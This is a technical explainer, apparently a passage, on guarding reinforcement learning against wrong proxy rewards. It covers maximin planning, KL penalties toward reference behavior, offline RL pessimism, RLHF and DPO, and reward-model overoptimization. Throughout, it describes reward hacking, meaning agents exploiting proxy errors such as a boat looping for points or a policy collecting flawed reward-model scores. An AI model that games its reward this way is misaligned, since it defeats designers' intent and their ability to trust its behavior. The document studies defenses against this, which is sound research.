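# Staying close to observed behavior as a hedge against a wrong reward function

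## Two ways to hedge against a wrong reward function

Reinforcement learning methods train a program, called the agent, to get as high a numerical score as it can. At each step the agent is in some state (the position of a robot, or the text of a conversation so far), takes an action (a turn of the wheels, or the next word) and moves to a new state. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The score comes from a reward function r, which assigns a number to every pair of state and action. The return J(π, r) is the average reward that π collects over time under r, usually with more weight on early steps than on late ones.

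For most tasks, nobody can write down the right reward function. The true reward scores behavior as the designers would want, but the learner usually has no access to it. The learner instead optimizes a proxy reward, which engineers have either written by hand or fitted to human judgments. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate a larger population of human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute. A designer might reasonably pick average speed as the proxy, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally.

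Optimization can exploit the errors in such a proxy. The proxy is the true reward plus an error, and because return is an average of rewards, a policy's proxy return is its true return plus the error it collects. Training raises this sum, so a policy that collects a unit of error scores as well as one that achieves a unit of real improvement. An error in a state that drivers almost never reach does no harm until an optimizer finds a way to get there, which is more likely when the optimizer can try more policies. Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in four realistic environments and a small gridworld. Proxy and true reward were correlated on the behavior of a starting policy, but optimizing the proxy broke the correlation and left the true reward lower than where it began. This is usually called reward hacking. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) recalls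 an older example, in which a racing boat in a video game looped in place to collect points instead of winning the race.

Designers who expect their proxy reward to be wrong somewhere can plan for many possible rewards at once, or they can use the single proxy but keep the agent's behavior close to what people have already observed.

### Planning for the worst reward in a set

To plan against many rewards, the designer replaces the proxy with an ambiguity set, R, which contains every reward function that the designer treats as possibly true. The planner scores each policy by the lowest return that any member of R gives it, and picks the policy whose lowest return is highest:

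max over π of min over r in R of J(π, r)

This is the maximin objective. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a small example with one state and two actions. Under one candidate reward, the first action is worth 1 and the second is worth 0; under the other, the values are swapped. A policy that always takes the same action has a worst case of 0. A policy that takes the first action with probability x has a worst-case expected reward per step of x or 1 − x, whichever is smaller, so the maximin policy chooses each action with probability one half and guarantees an expected reward of one half. This result depends on the agent never observing the rewards it earns. If it could, it would try one action and then know which to repeat. A designer with a doubtful proxy is in the harder position, because the true reward can't be observed during training.

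Choosing R is harder than computing a solution, at least in small problems. Return is linear in the reward, so a finite list of candidate rewards turns the maximin problem into a linear program, as Grand-Clément shows, and standard software can solve it. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, name three sources for R: bounds that a user or an expert sets in advance, answers to questions, and constraints that follow from watching what a user does.

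Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward function an engineer writes, the proxy, as evidence about the true reward. In their example, the proxy works well for a robot on a map of dirt, grass and a target. But it contains no penalty for lava, so when the robot encounters lava, the policy that maximizes the proxy drives straight through. Their method accounts for the fact that the engineer wrote the proxy for a map without lava. Any reward function that would have produced the same behavior on that map stays about as likely as the proxy, including functions that penalize lava heavily. A planner that avoids uncertain rewards therefore goes around the lava. The designer must still supply a space of possible rewards that includes functions penalizing lava.

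The members of R also need a common zero. Adding a constant to a single reward function doesn't change which policy is best, since every policy gains the same amount, but adding one to a member of a set can change the maximin policy. If we subtract 10 from the first candidate in the coin-flip example, that candidate becomes the worst case for every policy, so the maximin policy always takes the first action and the second candidate has no effect. One fix is to measure each reward against a baseline, and familiar behavior can serve as that baseline. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists comparison with some baseline features among the ways to compute a cautious policy, along with maximizing the worst case.

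Maximin planning fails in two ways that call for opposite fixes. The first occurs when every reward function in R shares the same error. Suppose that R holds a hundred reward functions that disagree about how bad grass is but all assign zero to lava. A route through the lava then has the same worst case as an otherwise identical route over harmless terrain that is also assigned zero. More generally, if every member of R is a sound reward plus the same error e, the worst-case return of a policy π is its worst case under the sound rewards plus J(π, e). Taking the minimum does not remove the error, and adding another hundred members with the same error would not help. Such an error is a blind spot, meaning that a safeguard cannot detect it because everything the safeguard relies on shares it. The guarantees in this literature explicitly assume that the true reward is in R. For example, *Robust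 Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) proves, under this assumption, a lower bound on how much a policy improves on the starting policy under the true reward.

Widening R makes it more likely to include the true reward, but if R is too wide, worst-case return can no longer rank policies. If R contains every function with values between −1 and 1, it certainly includes the true reward (suitably scaled), but it also includes the function that assigns −1 to everything. Every policy then has a worst-case return of −1 per step, so this measure can't distinguish a robot that avoids the lava from one that enters it.

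Real sets are narrower than that, but Regan and Boutilier observe that maximin still generally leads to conservative policies. They prefer minimax regret, which scores a policy by the most it could lose relative to the best policy for the same reward function. On twenty small random problems, their regret-based policies came much closer to the best achievable true return than maximin policies did. Some of that advantage came from better questions, since in the strongest variant the regret calculation also determined what the program asked the user. Minimax regret doesn't help when the set is unlimited. With one state, a handful of actions and every reward function between −1 and 1 allowed, the policy with the smallest maximum regret picks an action uniformly at random.

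The designer must therefore decide how wide to make the set, and there seems to be little to guide that choice. Liu and colleagues warn that too broad a set makes the policy overly cautious, and they admit only rewards that have a fixed correlation with the proxy on the starting policy's behavior. This correlation is supposed to describe how far the designer trusts the proxy, but they acknowledge that no principled method exists for choosing it. They searched over several values and settled on 0.3 for a traffic simulator and 0.9 for a simulator of blood glucose control.

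*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes what an agent might do when the set gets too wide. Its agent plans for the worst case over a set of world-models, each of which predicts both observations and rewards. A parameter determines how much of the agent's belief the set has to cover, so raising it adds more models. If no policy has a worst-case value above zero, the lowest possible value, the agent lets a mentor choose the action for that step. The mentor may be a human or a policy already known to be safe.

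### Staying near observed behavior

The other hedge starts from trusted behavior. It keeps one proxy, r̂, and subtracts a penalty for moving the trained policy away from a reference policy, π_ref, which is the observed or earlier behavior. The reference might be the driving of ordinary commuters, the decisions in a hospital's records, or a language model before reward training.

| | Maximin over rewards | Penalty on departures |
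|---|---|---|
| Objective | max over π of min over r in R of J(π, r) | max over π of J(π, r̂) − β · D(π, π_ref) |
| What the designer supplies | a set R, wide enough to contain the true reward and narrow enough to rank policies | one proxy r̂, a reference policy π_ref and a penalty strength β |

Here D is some measure of the difference between two policies, and β, the penalty strength, sets the penalty per unit of difference. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

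The case for this arrangement depends on how proxies are made. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually have some range of behavior in mind and write a reward that captures the goal within it. A learned reward is similar, since engineers fit it to judgments about the output of some earlier policy. In both cases, evidence supports the proxy on familiar behavior. Their definition of a proxy allows it to differ from the true reward by any amount in situations the reference policy rarely or never reaches. A policy that stays near the reference therefore spends most of its time in situations where people have, in effect, checked the proxy.

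The most common choice for D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single state, it is the sum over all actions of the action's probability under the trained policy times the logarithm of the ratio between that probability and the reference policy's. If the reference policy picks action A with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1, and training moves the policy to an even split, the KL divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Always picking A would give only 0.11, and always picking B would give 2.30. If the reference policy picked B once in a thousand times, always picking B would give 6.91, and if it never picked B, the divergence would be infinite.

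Now suppose the proxy assigns 1 to B and 0 to A, and β is 0.5. The reference policy has a penalized score of 0.1, the even split about 0.24, and always picking B about −0.15. The best policy under this objective therefore moves only part of the way toward B. At a β of 0.1, the penalty is too weak to prevent nearly all the probability from going to B. The stronger penalty gives up some reward if the proxy is right about B, but limits the damage if the proxy is wrong. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) gives the version for problems with many states, where the KL penalty is β times the divergence averaged over the states that the trained policy visits.

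KL divergence between policies compares action probabilities. The occupancy measure instead describes a policy's behavior by where it leads. It is the share of time that the policy spends in each state, or in each pair of state and action, with the same extra weight on early steps as in the return. For example, if a delivery robot spends 60 percent of its time in corridors, 39 percent in offices and 1 percent on a staircase, those three numbers are its occupancy measure over states. The return is the sum of each state-action pair's share multiplied by its reward.

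Coverage is how often the data contain the states a given policy would visit and the actions it would take there. The delivery robot's logs give good coverage of a new policy that keeps to corridors and offices, so they can be ample for judging it. They give poor coverage of a policy that mostly uses the stairs, and can be nearly useless for judging that one.

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from logged data alone, uses similar remedies for a different problem. Laidlaw and colleagues call its resemblance to their work superficial, because offline methods struggle with gaps in the data, while their own concern is a wrong reward function. A remedy's success with data gaps is somewhat encouraging, but it doesn't prove that a similar remedy will work when the reward function is wrong.

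Penalizing departures from the reference policy should still overlap a good deal with maximin planning. Liu and colleagues point out that their set doesn't limit how bad the worst reward can be where the reference policy never goes, which acts as a prohibitive penalty on going there. The unlimited set from earlier could not rank policies, but subtracting what the reference policy earns under each reward breaks the tie. The reference policy then scores exactly zero, and any policy with a different occupancy measure has a negative worst case, so the maximin choice is to copy the reference policy. For less extreme sets and milder penalties, Brekelmans and colleagues show that a penalized objective equals a maximin objective over a particular set of altered rewards.

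However, the penalty does not discourage copying bad behavior from the reference policy, because it is zero when the two policies are equal. If the commuters in the data all speed past a school, the trained policy can do the same without penalty. This leaves open how far staying close can substitute for a wider reward set, and which errors it fails to guard against.

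## How offline reinforcement learning penalizes poorly covered states

In offline reinforcement learning, engineers keep the agent near observed behavior because they have data on nothing else. The learner receives a fixed log in which each entry records a state s, the action a that the behavior policy took there, the reward r that followed and the next state s′. The behavior policy is whatever produced the log, such as a hospital's doctors, an older controller, or several programs in turn. Because the learner can't try anything new before deployment, this approach suits tasks where trial and error is costly or dangerous, but a mistaken estimate can persist throughout training.

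### Why actions missing from the log look too good

Most offline methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the return that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. The usual training rule is the Bellman update. For each entry in the log, it moves the estimate toward the logged reward plus the value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

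The discount γ, a number just below 1, sets how much less late rewards count.

The log contains r and s′, but the maximum is taken over every action possible in s′, including those that nobody took there. A neural network estimates values for those actions by extrapolating from the ones in the data, and no entry in the log can show that an estimate is wrong. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) introduced the term "extrapolation error" for mistakes that enter the update this way.

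Suppose the delivery robot's log contains only one action at a certain office door, going in, which is worth 5. Reversing down the corridor is worth 2, but the network outputs 9 for it, and the update uses the 9. If γ is 0.9 and the steps before the door earn nothing, the step that leads to the door gets a value of 8.1 instead of 4.5, and the step before that gets 7.3 instead of 4.05. The error raises the value of every route past the door. At a γ of 0.99, a common setting, the error shrinks by only 1 percent per step.

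An underestimate would have done no harm here, because the maximum would still have been 5 if the network had output 1 for reversing. The update therefore keeps overestimates and drops underestimates, so errors that average out to zero across actions still push values up. An agent that learns by acting would reverse down the corridor, collect 2 and lower its estimate, but an offline agent can't discover the error until after it is deployed.

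These failures were common in early experiments. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared methods on data from a single behavior policy. Standard algorithms did poorly, and even existing methods designed for fixed data did not outperform the policy that produced it.

### Subtracting a penalty based on counts

The remedy is pessimism, which means scoring an option by a low estimate of its value, and by a lower one where data are scarcer. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyze a simple version called pessimistic value iteration (PEVI). It applies to tasks that last a fixed number of steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, and it works backward from the last step. When there are few enough states and actions to count, each step goes as follows:

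1. For every state and action, average the logged rewards, plus the value already computed for the states that came next.
2. Subtract a penalty of c/√n(s, a), where n(s, a) is the number of times the log contains that action in that state and c is a constant.
3. Clip the result so that it lies between 0 and the number of steps left, the lowest and highest returns possible.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the state's value when computing the step before.

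The square root is there because the typical error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as much data. An action that never appears in the log gets the lowest possible value, so it can't be the maximum in step 4 unless every alternative is just as low. Jin and colleagues point out that the penalty is the exploration bonus from online learning with its sign flipped. Online learning adds the same quantity so that the agent tries unfamiliar actions and finds out what they are worth.

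The smallest example has one state and two actions, called arms after slot machines. The log contains 1,000 pulls of arm A, with an average reward of 0.6, and one pull of arm B, with a reward of 1.0. We can take the constant c from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average of n independent pulls is within 1.36/√n of the true mean at least 95 percent of the time.

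| Arm | Pulls | Average reward | Penalty | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.043 | 0.557 |
| B | 1 | 1.0 | 1.36 | −0.36, clipped to 0 |

A learner that compares only the averages picks B, while PEVI picks A. Each figure in the last column is a lower confidence bound, meaning that the arm's true mean is very likely to be at least that high.

One lucky pull is a weak reason to prefer B. If B pays 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, its first pull will be lucky in 30 percent of logs. With twenty such arms, each pulled once, at least one has a perfect average in more than 99.9 percent of logs, so the learner that relies on averages almost always picks a poor arm. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation. The same data determine both the choice of arm and the error in its estimate, so the learner can choose an arm because its estimate is too high.

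Pessimism loses reward when the rarely pulled arm is better. If B returns 1.0 on every pull, choosing A gives up 0.4 each time. B would need ten pulls, all returning 1.0, before its lower bound passed A's.

### What the guarantee requires

PEVI's guarantee compares the learned policy, π̂, with another policy, π\*, usually the best one available. In the two-arm case, assume that every average is within its penalty of the true value. The chosen arm's true value is then at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the lower bound for π\*'s arm, since otherwise PEVI would have chosen π\*'s arm. The lower bound for π\*'s arm is at most two penalties below its true value, because its average may be one penalty too low and PEVI subtracts another. So the loss is at most twice the penalty on π\*'s arm.

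Jin and colleagues prove the same result for tasks with many steps:

J(π\*, r) − J(π̂, r) ≤ 2 × (expected total penalty along π\*'s path)

The bound holds with high probability if the penalty exceeds the estimation error everywhere. If A is the better arm, the loss is at most 0.086. If B is better, the bound is 2.72, which is uninformative because no arm can lose more than 1.

The right-hand side depends only on how well the log covers π\*, not on where the learned policy goes. Earlier theory often required the log to cover every state and action reasonably well, which real logs rarely do. PEVI needs coverage of only one good policy, and that policy needn't be known in advance. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual form of this condition, called single-policy concentrability. For every state and action, the share of time π\*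 spends there, divided by the share of the data there, must stay below some finite number. If a good delivery policy spends half its time on the staircase and the log spends 1 percent there, the ratio is at least 50. The condition still holds, but the learner needs far more data. If the log never includes the staircase, the ratio is infinite and the condition fails.

When coverage is good enough, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of logged runs. Jin and colleagues also prove that when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method can do better from the same log by more than a factor that grows with the number of features and steps.

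Those factors matter in practice because they inflate the penalty. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses a penalty of order H/√n for countable problems, where H is the number of steps, and improves on the general linear analysis there by a factor equal to the number of state-action pairs. *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* (2022) likewise calls PEVI's penalty overly pessimistic. Its own penalty accounts for how much outcomes vary, and in simulations with 20, 30 and 50 steps, its advantage over PEVI grew with the number of steps. Even so, it outperformed versions with no penalty only once the sample was large. A valid lower bound can be too low to be useful for choosing between options.

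### Versions for large problems

Counting visits does not work when states are camera images or joint angles, because almost no state occurs twice. Practical methods need another sign that the data are thin. Three well-known methods are conservative Q-learning (CQL), TD3+BC, and model-based offline policy optimization (MOPO).

| Method | Formula | What the penalty acts on |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | choose Q to minimize: Bellman error + w · (average Q of sampled actions − average Q of logged actions) | values |
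| TD3+BC | choose π to maximize: average over the log of Q(s, π(s)) − β · (π(s) − a)² | actions |
| MOPO | replace the reward with: average predicted reward − η · σ(s, a) | rewards, and through them values |

The Bellman error in CQL's formula is the squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman update. In addition to minimizing this error, CQL uses a term that lowers the values of actions sampled mostly from the current policy and raises the values of actions in the log. When the policy picks the same actions as the log, the two effects cancel. When the policy favors an action that the log lacks, the value of that action falls until the policy stops favoring it or the Bellman error counteracts the penalty. The weight w sets the strength of the added term. *SpOiLer* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2024) cites a proof that value penalties of this kind yield a lower bound on the true value.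 PEVI also obtains a lower bound, using counts.

TD3+BC keeps the policy's actions close to the logged ones without changing how values are learned. TD3 is an online algorithm for continuous actions such as steering angles, and BC stands for behavior cloning, or imitating the log directly. The policy outputs one action π(s) per state, and the second term is β times the squared distance between π(s) and the logged action a. The method also rescales Q so that similar settings work on different datasets. If half the drivers in the log pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the squared-distance term alone is smallest at their average, which is straight ahead, toward the obstacle.

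In *SelfBC*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained TD3+BC at a range of β values. As they lowered β from its usual setting, the learned actions moved steadily away from the logged actions, and the scores first rose and then fell. They conclude that a tight constraint makes the learned policy resemble the behavior policy, whether that policy is good or bad, while a loose constraint often makes training collapse.

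Srinivasan and Knottenbelt explain that a constraint on actions can fail because the network that estimates values still gets no correction for actions outside the log. An overestimate for such an action can grow until it outweighs the constraint. For example, if an action's squared-distance penalty is 1 and its value is overestimated by 4, the policy takes it. Lowering the value prevents this, but requires a way to tell which values to lower and by how much.

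MOPO penalizes poorly covered states by using a set of learned models of the environment. Each model predicts the next state and the reward for any state and action. All of them train on the same log, so they tend to agree where the log has plenty of data and disagree where it has little. σ(s, a) is the standard deviation of their predictions of how the state will change. MOPO multiplies σ by a penalty weight, η, and subtracts the result from the average predicted reward. If that reward is 1.0, σ is 0.3 and η is 2, the policy trains on a reward of 0.4. This lets MOPO use simulated experience from outside the log, with a penalty that grows as the models disagree more. The simulated runs are very short, however. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) reports that MOPO scores best with runs of 0.5 to 1 percent of a real episode's length.

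Lowering values and constraining actions overlap. SpOiLer, Srinivasan and Knottenbelt's method, lowers an action's value in proportion to the logarithm of how rarely the behavior policy takes it. They show that this trains the policy as if its objective included a KL penalty for departing from the behavior policy. Li and colleagues list other forms of pessimism, including removing rare actions and training against an adversary, which amounts to maximin over value functions that fit the logged data.

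### How the methods compare

The results depend heavily on the data. Jackson and colleagues reimplemented ten methods and checked them on standard simulated locomotion tasks, with five training runs each. The table gives average scores for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Source of the log | Behavior cloning | TD3+BC | CQL | MOPO |
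|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 2.2 | 12.0 | 30.7 | 30.5 |
| Training history of a medium policy | 37.3 | 44.8 | 55.2 | 69.0 |
| Expert policy | 93.0 | 98.0 | 3.3 | 62.7 |

In these runs, the two methods that lower values did better on poor or mixed data than TD3+BC, which constrains actions, but TD3+BC did far better on expert data. The results on poor and expert data also held for the other two simulated robots. The results on mixed data were less consistent, because MOPO did badly on one of those robots. A likely reason for the overall pattern is that constraining actions keeps a method close to the behavior it copies, which limits its gains when that behavior is random but helps greatly when it is expert. These runs were a check that the code matched earlier results, so they don't show how the methods compare after equal tuning.

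Jackson and colleagues ran a separate test on nine datasets. They trained 20 policies per method with randomly drawn settings, then simulated an engineer who can try a handful of them in the real environment a limited number of times before choosing one. No method did well on every dataset. ReBRAC, a descendant of TD3+BC that penalizes departures from the logged actions in both the policy and the value estimates, led on five datasets for at least one testing budget. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates an action outside the log, did so on four. MOPO and two related model-based methods, which their original papers had tested only on locomotion, never ranked above sixth of ten on other tasks and failed to beat behavior cloning there.

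More testing did not always help this simulated engineer. Some policies had a mediocre average but an unusually high-scoring best run, so in the first few trials they could look better than policies that were reliably good.

In a much larger comparison from September 2026, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues tuned ten methods across 114 datasets, although not TD3+BC or MOPO themselves. CQL came last of ten on continuous control, where actions are quantities such as joint forces, but third of five on Atari games. On expert HalfCheetah data, CQL scored 0.04 even after tuning, while behavior cloning scored 0.96, where 1 means matching the average return in the log. The researchers suspected a fault in their code, but the original CQL implementation performed about as badly on the datasets they could compare.

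Imitation methods did best in that study. A network that copies short sequences of logged actions led on continuous control, and cloning only the better runs in the log led on Atari. Much of the performance on these benchmarks seems to come from staying close to decent behavior, whether or not a method also penalizes its value estimates.

### How much tuning matters

Omi and colleagues also compared the default settings of a popular software library with fully tuned ones, for six methods on 25 environments. The average of the middle half of the scores was 0.47 with the defaults, 0.70 with settings that had worked well in other environments, and 0.93 after full tuning. A random policy scores 0 on their scale, so the defaults typically recovered less than half of the gap between random behavior and the log. In 92 percent of the combinations of method and dataset across the whole study, changing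 the settings moved scores more than changing the random seed did.

For ReBRAC, the setting that mattered most on continuous control was how strongly it penalized the policy for departing from the logged data. For CQL, it was a threshold in the conservative term. Both settings control how pessimistic the method is. PEVI's theory sets the penalty from the number of data points and the desired confidence, but people tune these larger methods by trial and error.

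The trials usually take place in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes tuning from the log alone, using a prediction of how well each policy will do. The prediction correlated strongly with true performance, at a statistically significant level, on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. That is useful, but an engineer would not know in advance whether the same would be true of a new task.

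Tuning the penalty raises another problem when the reward function may be wrong. A benchmark scores each trial with a reward assumed to be correct. An engineer who has only a proxy would score trials with that proxy and pick the penalty that gives the policy the highest score, even if the score is high because of errors in the proxy.

### Wrong labels in well-covered states

All of this theory assumes that the log records the true reward. Jin and colleagues explicitly require the logged rewards and transitions to come from the problem the learner is meant to solve. Li and colleagues note that offline reinforcement learning's guarantees hold only under that condition. They also found that training on wrong rewards can sometimes still produce good behavior, but they attribute this to the behavior the log happens to contain, and no part of the method checks whether the logged rewards are correct.

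Suppose the two arms are now two sales scripts, each with 1,000 logged calls. Script A has a recorded success rate of 0.6, but the software counts calls that ended in a refund as successes, and the true rate is 0.2. Script C has a correctly recorded rate of 0.5. Both get the same penalty of 0.043, so PEVI compares 0.557 with 0.457 and picks A. With 100,000 calls each, the penalty falls to 0.004, but PEVI still picks A because the extra data only makes the estimate of the recorded rate more precise, and that rate still counts refunds as successes.

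Random labelling mistakes are less of a worry than errors that always go the same way, which do not average out. If the software errs equally often in both directions, the mistakes average out as the number of calls grows, and the penalty allows for what remains.

The regret bound shows how large the damage can be. Let the logged reward be r̂ = r + e, the true reward plus a systematic error. PEVI's guarantee then holds for r̂, and splitting each return into its two parts gives

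J(π\*, r) − J(π̂, r) ≤ 2 × (expected total penalty along π\*'s path) + J(π̂, e) − J(π\*, e)

The first term on the right shrinks toward zero as the log grows and covers π\* better. The other two terms are the error the learned policy collects minus the error π\* collects, and this difference can stay just as large no matter how long the log gets.

The penalties in methods for large problems also don't respond to errors in the logged rewards. If a policy takes the same actions as the log, CQL's two averages cancel and TD3+BC's squared distance is close to zero, whatever rewards the log recorded for those actions. MOPO's σ measures disagreement about the next state, so a wrong reward doesn't change it. Measuring disagreement about the reward instead would help little, since models trained on the same labels learn the same errors wherever the log is dense.

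## How the KL penalty works in preference training

Preference training teaches a language model to give answers that people like. It uses a learned proxy reward, and it usually keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself with a KL penalty. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Engineers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers. A frozen copy of the result serves as the reference policy, π_ref.
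2. The model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and people pick the answer they prefer in each pair.
3. Engineers fit a reward model to these choices. This second network gives any prompt x and answer y a score r̂(x, y).
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise its average score, minus the penalty.

Step 3 usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. That probability is σ(difference), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If an answer's reward is higher by 1, people prefer it 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, they prefer it 88 percent of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

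The people in step 2 compare only answers that the fine-tuned model wrote, which is why step 4 penalizes departures from that model. The objective is

max over π of E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and the policy's own answers. The prompt is the state, and the whole answer counts as one action.

### The policy that the penalty selects

This objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives in a few lines. Since the KL divergence averages log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers, the objective for one prompt is the average of r̂ − β · log(π/π_ref), which we can rewrite as −β times the average of

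log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β)] )

The values in square brackets don't sum to 1 over all possible answers. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), turns them into a policy:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole trajectories, so the result also holds for agents that act over many steps.

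*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs. The reference policy is the prior, and exp(r̂/β) measures how strongly the reward favors each answer. When β is small, the reward counts as nearly conclusive evidence, and when β is large, it changes the prior only modestly.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it sums over every possible text. It cancels, however, when we compare two answers to the same prompt:

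π\*(y₁|x) / π\*(y₂|x) = π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) × exp( [r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)] / β )

The new odds between two actions are the reference odds multiplied by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) states this rule in a study of image generators. In the earlier example with two actions, the reference policy picked B one time in ten, and B's proxy reward was higher by 1. At a β of 0.5, B's odds of 1 to 9 grow by a factor of 7.4, which gives B a probability of 45 percent. At a β of 0.1, they grow by a factor of about 22,000, and B's probability rises above 99.9 percent.

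An answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, however high its reward. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so exact zeros are uncommon. But reinforcement learning only learns from answers the policy produces, and the policy will hardly ever produce an answer with a probability of one in a billion.

If an answer has probability p under the reference model and all the other answers have equal rewards, its reward must exceed theirs by about β · log(1/p) for its probability to reach one half after training, where β is the weight on the KL penalty.

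| Reference probability | Lead needed at β = 0.05 | Lead needed at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.69 | 6.9 |

The lower setting is realistic. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tried values between 0.03 and 0.15 for ordinary training in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At a β of 0.05, a one-in-a-million answer can become as common as all the others together if the reward model mistakenly gives it a lead of 0.69. That is a modest lead, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that people would prefer the answer two times in three. The required lead is so small because it grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the answer's original probability; a χ² penalty would require a lead roughly proportional to 1/p itself.

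When two answers have the same reward, the trained policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them at any β. He and colleagues regard this as a failure when the reference policy rarely produces one of two equally good images, because the trained policy will rarely produce it either.

### Computing the penalty token by token

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the answer is the product of its token probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give the answer is therefore a sum over tokens. During training, the policy writes an answer, the reference model computes the probability it would have given each token in the same place, and the program adds up the differences in log-probability.

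Suppose an answer has three tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reference gives 0.25, 0.4 and 0.9. The first two tokens each contribute log 2, or 0.69, and the third contributes nothing. The total is 1.39, so the penalty is 0.14 if β is 0.1. The total for a single answer can be negative if the reference gives it a higher probability than the policy does, but the average over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which is never negative. Some programs subtract the penalty from the reward, while others, including the one Ackermann and colleagues used, add it to the training loss. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that many programs also adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target.

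### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, but it keeps the reference policy. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) sets out the steps. Solving the formula for π\* for the reward gives

r̂(x, y) = β · log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Any policy therefore implies a reward function for which it would be the best policy. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z(x) cancels. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the training loss is

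−log σ( β · [ log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ] )

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so the bracket is zero and the implied chance that people prefer y_w is 50 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the policy must multiply the reference odds between the two answers by 9^(1/β). That is a factor of 81 at a β of 0.5 and about 3.5 billion at a β of 0.1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes β as explicitly setting the balance between the distance penalty and the optimization. However, the loss includes only the answers in the dataset, so it doesn't directly measure how far the policy has moved on other answers.

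### How the true reward changes with KL divergence

Researchers had often seen the score of the proxy, here a reward model, keep rising after the answers had started to get worse. This stage of training is called overoptimization. Measuring it requires a great many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score stood in for the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of these labels. They then optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy.

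The experiments used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer chosen from ten samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The answer chosen from a hundred was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for a single question are noisy, and at n = 30,000 an answer about potholes scored higher than "A sponge" on both measures.

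Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed simple curves. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial gold score set to zero, the fits were

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

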